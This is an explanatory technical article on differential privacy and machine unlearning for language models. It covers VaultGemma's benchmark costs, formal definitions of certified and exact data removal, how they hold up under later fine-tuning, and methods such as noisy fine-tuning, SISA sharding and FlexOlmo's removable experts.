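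The researchers also placed about a thousand photographs in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. A reader of the fine-tuning guarantee would expect it to protect these photographs. At ε = 0.5, a membership test with a 0.1% false-positive rate should find at most 0.16% of members, but the attack found 2.5%. At ε = 1, the limit was 0.27%, and the attack found 4.2%. The mathematics of the fine-tuning step was correct in both cases, but pretraining had no finite ε, so the total ε for these photographs under composition is infinite.

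These were small models, and the private fine-tuning trained only the last layer, leaving the other pretrained weights unchanged. Retraining most of the weights on another task, without differential privacy, reduced the share found from 2.0% to 1.1%. So heavier fine-tuning weakens the traces of pretraining, but no theorem bounds the effect. An attacker who can download the base model can also attack it directly, without using the fine-tuned one.

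Starting from a privately pretrained base extends the guarantee to the pretraining data. Google lists this among VaultGemma's intended uses, for fields such as healthcare and finance. If someone fine-tunes VaultGemma with DP-SGD at ε = 0.5, a record that appears once in each dataset has ε = 2.5, which is a factor of about 12 (e^2.5). However, they have to start from VaultGemma to get this guarantee.

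### What private pretraining costs

The VaultGemma team compared its model with Gemma 3 1B, a recent model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E | easier school science | 51.78 | 51.10 | 71.34 |
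| ARC-C | harder school science | 26.45 | 39.78 | 38.31 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a sensible continuation | 39.09 | 47.91 | 61.04 |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 68.00 | 70.51 | 77.37 |
| SIQA | social situations | 46.16 | not given | 49.28 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a text | 62.04 | 61.80 | 68.75 |
| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 11.24 | 6.00 | 39.75 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. That is slightly generous, because VaultGemma scores below GPT-2 on three of the six benchmarks they share. GPT-2's ARC-C score is higher than even Gemma 3's, which is odd and may be an error. VaultGemma does barely better than guessing on ARC-C's four-choice questions.

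The largest gap is in recall of facts. This is expected, because DP-SGD treats a fact that appears on only a few pages the same way as a secret that does. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles from a title alone, then used a second model to split each article into separate claims and check them against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, the real article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those of Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training data. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1%, even though all of the Wikipedia articles postdate its training. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but VaultGemma scored below every other Gemma model on all three sets of topics.

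In the same work, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass over the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. This threshold can't be general, because VaultGemma has a stricter ε and still learned some facts. VaultGemma was trained with very large batches, and averaging over more examples leaves less noise in each update.

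Large batches are also the main reason DP-SGD takes so much computation. It adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the gradients whether the batch has a hundred sequences or half a million, so a developer has to enlarge the batch to reduce the noise relative to the signal. The computation for a training run is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens processed. With a fixed compute budget, larger batches therefore require a smaller model or fewer steps.

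McKenna and colleagues worked out the best compromise by training models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels and interpolating between the results. They found that, for a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ weights, compared with about 10¹⁰ for the best ordinary model. For ε between 1 and 10, they recommend training on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, whereas the usual advice without privacy is about 20.

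VaultGemma fits this pattern. It trained for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, processing 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per weight. This took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have trained an ordinary model with around 50 billion weights at 20 tokens per weight.

More computation cannot always make up for this. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found that extra computation stops helping at around 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million weights. Past that point, the developer needs data from more people or a larger ε. For a model with a billion weights, they suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. VaultGemma, a model of that size, reached ε = 2, but its guarantee treats each of the 12.7 billion sequences in its training mixture as a separate individual. A guarantee for whole persons could not include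 that many individuals, because there are only about eight billion people.

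## Which definitions of data removal survive later fine-tuning?

Few developers have pretrained their models with differential privacy, so most released models have no finite ε for anyone's data. When a person asks the developer of such a model to remove their records, the developer has to change weights that already depend on those records. Researchers use at least four definitions of successful removal. Under two of them, the removal survives any later fine-tuning, for the same reason that a differential privacy guarantee does.

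### Four definitions of removal

Let A be the training algorithm and D the training set, which consists of the forget set F and the retain set R. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained weights A(D), together with D and F, and returns new weights.

Exact removal requires these new weights to have the same probability distribution as A(R), the weights from training without the forget set. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) states this definition for a single record. Retraining from scratch satisfies it, but some simple models can satisfy it with much less computation. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case by finding the most similar one, so deleting a stored example removes it exactly. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that a model can allow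 perfect removal without being differentially private.

Certified removal allows a small difference between the two distributions. In the version that Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use, there must be an algorithm Ā such that for every D, every F and every set S of possible weights,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(R) ∈ S] + δ
Pr[Ā(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

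These are the inequalities of differential privacy, applied to an unlearned model and a reference model. They protect only the forget set, so the unlearned model may still reproduce the retain set word for word.

The certifying algorithm, Ā, appears only in the proof, and nobody has to run it. It uses only R, so the reference model it produces can contain nothing from F. Guo and colleagues take Ā to be ordinary training on R. Koloskova and colleagues usually take it to be retraining on R and then applying U with an empty forget set, so that the reference model also includes any noise U adds to the weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) makes the same choice and stresses that "certified" means closeness to this reference distribution, not success in a particular audit.

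The definition does not guarantee a useful model, since a U that replaces every model with a list of zeros satisfies it with ε = 0. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves another limit, which applies to methods whose proof is meant to work for every training algorithm. Any training algorithm can be altered to return a blank model whenever the data contains a certain marker record. Suppose one developer trains without the marker and deletes F, while another trains with the marker and deletes both F and the marker. Both end up with the same retain set, so U has to return nearly the same distribution of weights to both. But the second developer gave U a blank model, so U had to build its result from the retain set. Such a method therefore amounts to retraining, and a method that does better needs a proof that relies on some property of the training algorithm.

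A weaker definition compares the unlearned model with a retrained one only on chosen tests. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes each test as a readout function, which turns a model into a number, such as its accuracy on the forget set or how many passes over that set it needs to relearn the data. TOFU, a common benchmark, compares the probabilities that the two models assign to right and wrong answers. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that some later work used TOFU without the retrained model and only checked whether the right answers had disappeared.

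That check measures suppression, the fourth definition, under which removal succeeds if the model no longer produces the content. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) notes that a suppressed model can pass the usual tests of forgetting and general usefulness while still differing from a retrained one. Retrained models met the paper's own pass-or-fail criteria, which use fixed thresholds, in only one of 45 cases.

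Exact removal implies certified removal, and certified removal implies a close match to the retrained model on every test, because test results are computed from the weights. Suppression neither follows from these definitions nor implies them. A model retrained without a document may still answer a question about it from what it learned elsewhere, and an unlearned model that refuses then differs from the retrained one. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) warns that a stock refusal can be strong evidence that the content was in the forget set.

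### Why certified removal carries over

Let X be the unlearned weights and Y the weights of the reference model, and let g be everything a third party does to a model after release. The proof of the post-processing theorem works here with X and Y in place of the weights trained with and without a record. If S is a set of later versions and T the set of all weights that g turns into a member of S, then

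Pr[g(X) ∈ S] = Pr[X ∈ T]
≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ T] + δ
= e^ε · Pr[g(Y) ∈ S] + δ

Exchanging X and Y gives the other inequality, and averaging extends both to a randomized g, as before. For exact removal, ε and δ are zero, so the two models still have identical distributions after fine-tuning.

The third party may even fine-tune on the forget set if it has copies of the deleted documents. F is fixed in the definition, so the inequalities still compare the result with the same fine-tuning applied to the reference model.

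If removal is defined as a match on chosen tests, the proof fails at its middle line. The developer has established the inequality only for the sets that the tests pick out, and fine-tuning the model before testing it picks out a different set. This is also why a low extraction rate does not carry over. Adding relearning time to the tests covers only one way of fine-tuning.

An unlearned model can disagree with a retrained one even without fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues slightly altered photographs that image classifiers were supposed to have forgotten. For more than 7% of the forgotten photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the unlearned model still recognized altered versions that a retrained model did not. Two retrained models can also disagree about a picture because training involves chance, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that unlearning failed.

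Suppression does not involve comparing the model's weights with any reference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which computes internal representations of the text, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing only the decoder can make the output reveal almost nothing about the deleted content, but the representations still reveal as much as before. Anyone with the weights can discard the altered decoder and train a new one on those representations.

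### How fast a certified model relearns

Suppose somebody fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set and counts the steps until it can recite a deleted document. The proof covers this count too, because it is a result of fine-tuning. For every number of steps n,

Pr[unlearned model recites it within n steps] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model recites it within n steps] + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. If the reference model would learn the document within 100 steps in 10% of runs, then at ε = 0.1 the unlearned model does so in at most about 11% of runs, leaving δ aside. At ε = 2, the limit is 74%. The two models therefore relearn at nearly the same speed only if ε is well below the value of 2 that VaultGemma's developers reported for private training.

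The bound allows fast relearning. If the reference model can memorize a short document in a few passes, the unlearned model probably can too. Fast relearning is a sign of failed removal only if the reference model learns the same material more slowly, so Yoon and colleagues recommend also running any such recovery test on a retrained model.

### A single weight that keeps a secret

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with one weight, θ, whose output is θ. The weight starts at 0, and the model trains on one sensitive example, whose label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and on many harmless examples with the label 0. The error on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)², so a training step with step size η moves θ a fraction η of the way to y.

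Take η = 0.1. The step on the sensitive example moves θ from 0 to 0.1 · Y, and every later step on a harmless example multiplies it by 0.9. After k harmless steps,

θ = 0.1 · 0.9^k · Y

After 100 harmless steps, θ is about ±0.0000027. A test that rounds the output to three decimal places gives zero, as it would for a model that never trained on the sensitive example. But the sign of θ is still Y, so the weight contains the whole secret no matter how many harmless steps follow.

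Further training on the retain set is a common unlearning method, but here it has only hidden the label. A third party who does not know Y can recover it by fine-tuning the model to do worse on the harmless examples. Each step multiplies θ by 1.1, and after about 135 steps the output is close to Y. The reference model starts at exactly 0, so the same fine-tuning leaves it there.

Fine-tuning both models on the sensitive example would not reveal the difference. Each step shrinks the distance to Y by the same factor in both models, and the unlearned model starts only 0.0003% closer. Equal relearning speed therefore does not prove certified removal, even though certified removal implies it.

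This model fails the definition of certified removal, as it should. If Y is +1, the unlearned weight is positive with probability 1 and the reference weight is positive with probability 0, so the inequality holds only for δ = 1, which guarantees nothing. Guo and colleagues likewise point out that a definition requiring only numerically close weights is not enough, because a small nonzero weight can still reveal the record.

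U can solve this problem by also adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to θ. An observer can then learn almost nothing about Y from the sign of the result, and fine-tuning that enlarges the trace also enlarges the noise. The reference model needs noise of the same size, because otherwise its weight would be exactly 0 and easy to recognize. With noise in both, the two distributions are bell curves whose centres lie 0.0000027 apart, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0.01 and δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. For a model with billions of weights, it is difficult to find a bound on the trace small enough that the noise needed to hide it doesn't ruin the model.

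Inspecting the finished weights for traces of a record cannot replace a proof that it was removed, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They replaced batches of training data with other batches that produced almost the same training steps, so practically the same weights could have come from training with or without a given record. They conclude that removal is a property of the procedure, which must be audited, and they reject every definition based on the resulting weights. Their argument rules out definitions that measure the distance between two sets of weights. Certified removal is less vulnerable to this argument because it compares everything that two procedures might produce, but nobody can verify it from the weights alone.

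### When someone has the old model

The map g may use the forget set, but it must not use the original weights A(D), because they depend on F in ways that the definition does not limit. If the developer published the original model before the removal, anyone who kept a copy can use that instead. Having both versions can reveal even more. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) guided extraction with the differences between a model's predictions before and after exact removal, which significantly increased how much deleted text leaked. For open weights, certified removal therefore protects a person only against those who never obtained the earlier version.

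Removing one person's data can also expose people who did not ask for removal. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a median in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars, and the published median is 40. If Alice, who earns 60, withdraws her figure, the new median (taking the lower of the two middle values) is 30, which is another person's salary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for a certain artificial task, an attacker who controls a small number of records and deletes them one by one can reconstruct almost the whole dataset from the results of perfect retraining.

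Removal requests may also carry information. Suppose a model's answers reveal that Alice's post mentions Bob, and Bob therefore asks the developer to remove his records. Even if the developer removes both people's data exactly, the absence of Bob's data still reflects Alice's post. The definition of Koloskova and colleagues covers a series of requests only if nobody chooses them in response to earlier models.

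### Repeated facts and paraphrases

After an article is correctly removed, a model can still retain a fact from it if other articles in the retain set report that fact, as in the earthquake example. Yoon and colleagues consider this the right result because the fact also comes from data the model is allowed to use, but it counts as a failure if removal is defined as suppression.

Exact duplicates are harder. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle from borrowed bricks. Two friends lend identical bricks, the builder uses only one, and its owner wants it back. The question is whether the builder may return the other friend's brick and leave the castle alone. Under certified removal, the answer depends on the training algorithm. If two people contributed the same text and one withdraws it, the developer may leave the weights unchanged only if training on one copy gives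 nearly the same distribution of weights as training on two.

Similarly, if F contains only the original wording, the reference model still trains on any paraphrase in the data, so certified removal allows the unlearned model to retain the paraphrase's content. It may even allow the model to reproduce the original wording. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) pretrained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages that a model completed word for word. The researchers then removed every training sequence that shared a run of tokens of a set length with those passages, and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed some of the passages exactly. Some passages were easy to predict, and others remained in the data as fragments too short for the filter to catch.

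The developer has to find paraphrases and near-copies of the data and add them to the forget set, because no definition identifies them. Lowering the probability of the original wording is not a substitute. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss methods that did this but only shifted the probability to paraphrases.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for records and "unlearning" for topics, and each has a different reference model. Untraining uses the model trained on R, as in the definitions above. Unlearning uses a model trained without F_full, the set of all examples of the topic in D, even though the developer may supply only some of them as the forget set. In their example, a dataset has many circles and few stars, and the forget set contains two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles because it learned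 about circles from the other circles, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong.

If a developer can list F_full, unlearning a topic is the same as certified removal with a larger forget set, and the proof applies unchanged, but usually nobody can list it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* distinguishes information that literally appears in the training data from latent information, which a model can derive from that data. A person's illness may be latent in a hundred posts about symptoms and prescriptions, none of which names it. A general skill may have no natural set of examples to list.

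The case for untraining is strongest when someone has withdrawn permission to use particular data. The forget set is then a definite list, so success does not depend on anyone's opinion about where a topic ends. Untraining can require removing skills the model gained from the data, as well as the data itself. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that became better at mathematics by training on another company's worked solutions without permission. The model could refuse to repeat those solutions and still keep the improvement, whereas a model retrained without them would lose any skill that came only from them. Untraining may also have unwelcome effects, since a model that no longer has the facts about a person may invent some.

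Unlearning makes more sense than untraining when the danger is a model's knowledge or behavior, regardless of which records it came from. If a developer untrains a few documents about a toxin, a membership test may find no sign of them while the model can still explain how to make the toxin from other sources. Unlearning also makes more sense when the developer has found only some of the corrupted training data. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which untraining methods failed badly in this situation. However, unlearning requires somebody to decide how far the topic extends, for example whether removing knowledge of how to build a bomb includes removing the relevant chemistry.

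Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of specified records, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". A developer's claim to have "unlearned" something is therefore clear only if it comes with a reference model.

Suppose a man wants a model to forget an old conviction reported in forty news articles. Untraining his own posts would not help, because other people wrote the articles. If the developer puts all forty in the forget set and certifies their removal, nobody can use fine-tuning to recover what the model learned from them, apart from the small allowance for ε and δ. But anyone can fine-tune the model on the articles still on the web, and it will relearn the conviction, as the reference model would given the same fine-tuning.

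## Can provable removal be achieved for large neural networks?

Certified removal is useful only if it takes much less compute than retraining and still leaves a good model. No published method seems to do both for ordinary networks with billions of weights. The methods that come closest either add noise to the weights or require the developer to prepare for removal before training begins.

### Fine-tuning that creates a guarantee

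Fine-tuning is usually a threat to promises about training data, but Koloskova and colleagues use it to produce a guarantee. Their method is noisy fine-tuning. Before releasing the model, the developer does the following, using only the retain set:

1. Treat all the weights as one long vector. If its length exceeds a radius C₀, scale it down to C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained examples and clip it to length C₁.
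3. Move the weights a step of size γ against the clipped gradient, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
4. Repeat the clipped, noisy step until there have been T of them.
5. Fine-tune as usual on the retain set, without clipping or noise, to repair the damage.

The guarantee already holds when the noisy steps end. The ordinary fine-tuning afterwards does not use the forget set, so it is post-processing, just like fine-tuning by a third party.

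The proof compares two runs of the noisy steps, one starting from the original model and one from a model trained without the forget set. Clipping keeps the starting points within 2C₀ of each other. Both runs use the same retained examples, but their gradients can differ because their weights do, so each step can push the runs up to 2γC₁ further apart. Over T steps, the noise must mask a total distance of 2(C₀ + C₁γT). Masking a distance a in one step gives a privacy loss proportional to a²/σ². If the T steps share the distance equally, the total loss is proportional to (C₀ + C₁γT)²/(Tσ²), so more steps allow less noise in each. Most earlier proofs needed a convex or smooth error function, which excludes most neural networks, but this one works for any error function.

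The noise that suffices for (ε, δ) is

σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) / (ε²T) · (C₀ + C₁γT)²

Koloskova and colleagues suggest the step size γ = C₀/(C₁T), which makes the last bracket equal to 2C₀. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, T = 1,000 and C₀ = 1, σ is then about 0.64 per weight per step.

Noise of this size is added to every weight. In a model with a billion weights, the noise vector from a single step has a length of about 0.64 × √10⁹, or 20,000, while the clipped model has a length of at most 1. Changing the radius does not help, because the noise grows in proportion to it. Adding steps does not help either, because the noise accumulated over all T steps is √T · σ, which is about 20 per weight whatever T is. The clipped gradients can move the model by at most 1 in total, so they cannot repair it during the noisy phase.

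The experiments used much smaller networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In both, the forget set was a random tenth of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Koloskova and colleagues used a tighter version of the noise formula, but in the CIFAR-10 run they show in full, accuracy still fell almost to zero during the noisy steps, then recovered during ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how many passes over the data the CIFAR-10 network needed to reach a given accuracy.

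| Target accuracy | Retraining | All noise added at once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning needs 44% fewer passes than retraining to reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 23% fewer to reach 50%, which is still low for that dataset. To get higher accuracy, Koloskova and colleagues froze a larger network already trained on public images and trained only a new three-layer head on the private data. The frozen part was not trained on the forget set, so a certificate for the head covers the whole model. This model reached 85% on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining the head. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A head trained using DP-SGD, with enough noise to cover the whole forget set as a group,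 never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even at ε = 50.

Noisy fine-tuning can outperform differential privacy when the forget set is large, but its advantage over retraining is small. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to models with very many weights.

### Retraining in disguise

The advantage is probably small because noisy fine-tuning has a certificate that works for every training algorithm. By Gunn's marker-record argument, any method with such a certificate amounts to retraining.

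Suppose U is certified for every training algorithm. Take any algorithm A and any record x* outside the training set D. Define a new algorithm B that returns a blank model, ⊥, if its data contains x*, and otherwise does the same as A. Since U is also certified for B, there must be a certifying algorithm B̄ that uses only retained data. Writing ≈ for "within (ε, δ)", we can apply the definition to two removals that leave the same retain set R:

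U(A(D), D, F) ≈ B̄(R)
U(⊥, D ∪ {x*}, F ∪ {x*}) ≈ B̄(R)

Both left-hand sides are close to B̄(R), so they are within 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ of each other. This means U produces nearly the same models from a blank as from the trained model. The proof does not rule out certified methods, but Gunn warns against relying on a certificate without proving that the resulting model is useful.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* makes a similar argument about noisy fine-tuning. Its certificate holds for any two starting points inside the clipping radius, including random weights. If the method produces a bad model in 1% of runs from the trained model, then at ε = 1 it does so in at most about 2.7% of runs from random weights, leaving δ aside. Starting from random weights would therefore give a similar result in the same number of steps, so the method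 cannot both guarantee a good model and be faster than the fastest way of retraining.

The settings of the CIFAR-10 run that Koloskova and colleagues show in full support the same conclusion. That run also shrank the weights by half at every step, so after 30 noisy steps the direct contribution of the original weights was less than a billionth of its initial size. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery afterwards as a sign that some earlier training survived. It seems more likely that the noisy steps gave the network a better starting point than the random one used for retraining.

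To avoid this limit, a proof could use a property of training that Gunn calls stability, which roughly means that a measurement on the model changes smoothly as training examples are given less weight. If stability holds, a developer can do extra computation during training and later predict how a model retrained without certain examples would score on that measurement. Gunn tested this on a tiny language model trained on names, predicting what its error on "max" would have been without the 18 training names that contain an x. The scheme could help to check a removal, but it predicts the retrained model's behaviour without producing its weights, so the developer has no new model to release.

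### Adding noise to one part at a time

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection* reports that standard noisy fine-tuning reduced a small image transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. The paper also proves that this type of proof requires a minimum amount of noise per step, regardless of the number of steps, though a different type of proof might allow less.

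The proposed remedy is to divide the weight space into k orthogonal subspaces. The developer runs the noisy steps in one subspace at a time, keeping everything outside it fixed. Every subspace must be treated, because traces of the forget set may be anywhere. The privacy losses add up across the subspaces, so each is allotted a share of the total. The noise has the same standard deviation as before, but each step disturbs only 1/k of the dimensions, so the model stays closer to a working state throughout.

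The other change addresses the limit on methods that work for every training algorithm by replacing the worst-case distance with an estimate. Clipping assumes that the original and retrained models could be as far apart as the radius allows, but two models trained on nearly the same data are usually much closer. To estimate the distance, the researchers train ten pairs of models. Both models in a pair use the same random choices, but one is trained on the full data and the other with some examples replaced. The researchers then measure how far apart the two models are.

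With both changes, a classifier kept a test accuracy of 83.4% after removal of one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, against 86.1% for a retrained model. Removal took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 for retraining. On random deletions of a tenth of the data, the new method also lost less accuracy than noisy fine-tuning with the same estimated distance, so the subspaces themselves help.

This is the best result so far for certified removal from an ordinary network, but the certificate depends on the estimated distance. Ten pairs are too few to show that larger distances are as rare as δ = 10⁻⁵ requires. If the estimate is too low, the developer can recalculate ε for the same run, but the guarantee will be weaker. Making the estimate also takes more computation than ten retrainings, so it is worthwhile only if the developer reuses it for many similar requests. The networks had at most about 11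 million weights, and even one retraining of a large language model is usually too expensive.

### Removal without the retain set

Noisy fine-tuning needs the retain set, which for a language model may contain trillions of tokens. Many methods for language models use only the forget set instead. The simplest is gradient ascent, which changes the weights at each step to make the text in the forget set less likely.

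*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that such methods cannot work reliably for models trained in stages. Its theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so they end with slightly different weights. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. Each step multiplies the difference between their weights by a factor greater than 1 in the directions spanned by the forget examples. At a factor of 1.1, for example, the difference grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and after enough steps at most one model can be close to any given reference model. A method without access to the training order cannot distinguish the two models.

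The theorem does not cover large neural networks, so Yu and colleagues tested five language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and then tried to unlearn that stage. The other stages kept their order, so all four versions have the same reference model. The table shows how far the average log probability of the refusals fell after one pass of gradient ascent. A fall of 1 means they became about 2.7 times less likely.

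| Base model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

Every model unlearned the refusals most slowly when it had just learned them, and in the largest Qwen model the refusals became more likely. The side effects also depended on the training order. After gradient ascent, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on school mathematics problems rose by 12 points in one version and 36 in another. Two other methods that use only the forget set gave similarly inconsistent results. In another test, unlearning one wording of an unsafe answer also suppressed a second wording in only two of six training orders.

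Yu and colleagues found that the same procedure on the same forget set produces different results, and a guarantee would have to hold for all of them. They did not compare the results with a retrained model, so the experiments don't show which came closest. The argument about guarantees does not apply to methods that use the retain set or change the original training.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows what these methods lack, using a simple learner that takes labelled points on a line and returns the leftmost positive one. Suppose two datasets both have their leftmost positive point at 3, but the next positive point is at 5 in the first and at 90 in the second. The learner produces the same model, "3", from both. If the point at 3 is deleted, the correct model becomes "5" for the first dataset and "90" for the second. An unlearning method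 that receives only the model and the deleted point cannot be right in both cases, because its input is the same.

Storing more information about the data in the model could solve this, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much more is needed. For the same kind of learner, with 1,000 records at a million possible positions, the ordinary model in their construction contains about 10 bits of information about the data. Supporting the exact removal of any 100 records would require at least about 1,000 bits. They obtain similar bounds for other simple learners, including a regression whose ordinary output reveals nothing about the data.

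Nobody has worked out these bounds for large networks, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether the text that such networks already memorize could serve the purpose. If a model's weights are public, anyone can examine what it stores, so making it store more about the training data to allow later removal would defeat much of the point. It makes more sense for the developer to store the extra information privately.

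### Planning for removal before training

The oldest such plan for neural networks is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions, for instance by vote. Each shard is further divided into slices, which are added to training one at a time, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each one. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the last checkpoint before the record was added. The removal is exact because the other models were never trained on the record.

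With 20 shards, removing one record means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. But 60 random requests would leave only about 5% of the shards untouched (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). *IDSISA* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for retraining by using the models of unaffected shards as teachers for the affected ones, and it retrains from scratch if a request affects every shard. It also assigns records to shards by their estimated influence on training. That could weaken the guarantee, because a deleted record may have affected which shards other records were assigned to.

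Sharding works poorly for large language models. Running twenty full-size models takes twenty times as much compute as running one, and each model learns from only a twentieth of the data.

A developer can instead train a single model and keep a detailed log. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate for every small batch. To remove some examples, the system returns to a checkpoint from before their first use and repeats the rest of the training, replacing them with blank entries of zero weight. On a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate run without the examples. The method needs no noise, and no fine-tuning could reveal a difference between the two models.

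This shows that exact removal is possible at that size, but it can take a lot of compute. If 99 deleted examples lie at random points in the training, the earliest will on average come 1% of the way through, so the developer has to repeat about 99% of the run. X tested the method on further training of existing models, on a single processor and with fixed software. The method cannot remove anything from the original pretraining, because no such log exists for it.

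*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes data without repeating any training, but it can remove only whole datasets. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The developer first trains an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on public text. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes all of it, and adds one new expert per layer, which trains only on that owner's data. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that determines when the router uses the new expert. Finally, the developer combines all the experts and their lists into one model, which has 37 billion weights in the full version.

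To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's experts and router entries. The remaining parameters are exactly what they would have been if the owner had never taken part, so this is exact removal for a large language model. It takes almost no computation. Across 31 tasks, the full model averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

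The 52.4 average was measured with an optional last step that slightly weakens the removal guarantee. Each owner picks public documents that resemble the private ones, and the developer tunes the whole router on them. The other experts' router entries then depend slightly on the owner's data, even after the owner's expert is removed. Without this step the average is 51.3, so strict removal lowers the score by about one point.

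The design also can't remove one person's records without retraining the expert that contains them, which takes 50 billion tokens. And it doesn't remove copies of a document that are in the public data.

### When someone fine-tunes the combined model

The removal survives fine-tuning if the developer deletes the expert first, because the fine-tuning then starts from weights that never depended on the deleted data. It generally does not hold if somebody fine-tunes the combined model before the developer deletes the expert.

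Fine-tuning can spread a secret from an expert to shared weights, even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing about the secret. For example, suppose a model's output is the sum of a shared weight s and an expert weight e. The shared weight starts at 0, and the expert has learned a secret Y, which is +1 or −1, so e = Y. A third party then fine-tunes both weights on a harmless example whose correct output is 0. Training shifts both weights by the same amount until their sum is 0, which leaves e = Y/2 and s = −Y/2. Deleting the expert now leaves a model that outputs −Y/2, and the sign of that output reveals the secret. The secret reached the shared weight because the error used to update that weight depended on the expert's output.

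The same happens in a large model whenever the expert helps compute the output while other weights are training. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), which keeps each user's information in a separate file, states that exact removal requires that gradients from a user's data never reach the shared weights. In the two-weight model, even an ordinary gradient prevents exact removal once the expert has influenced the output.

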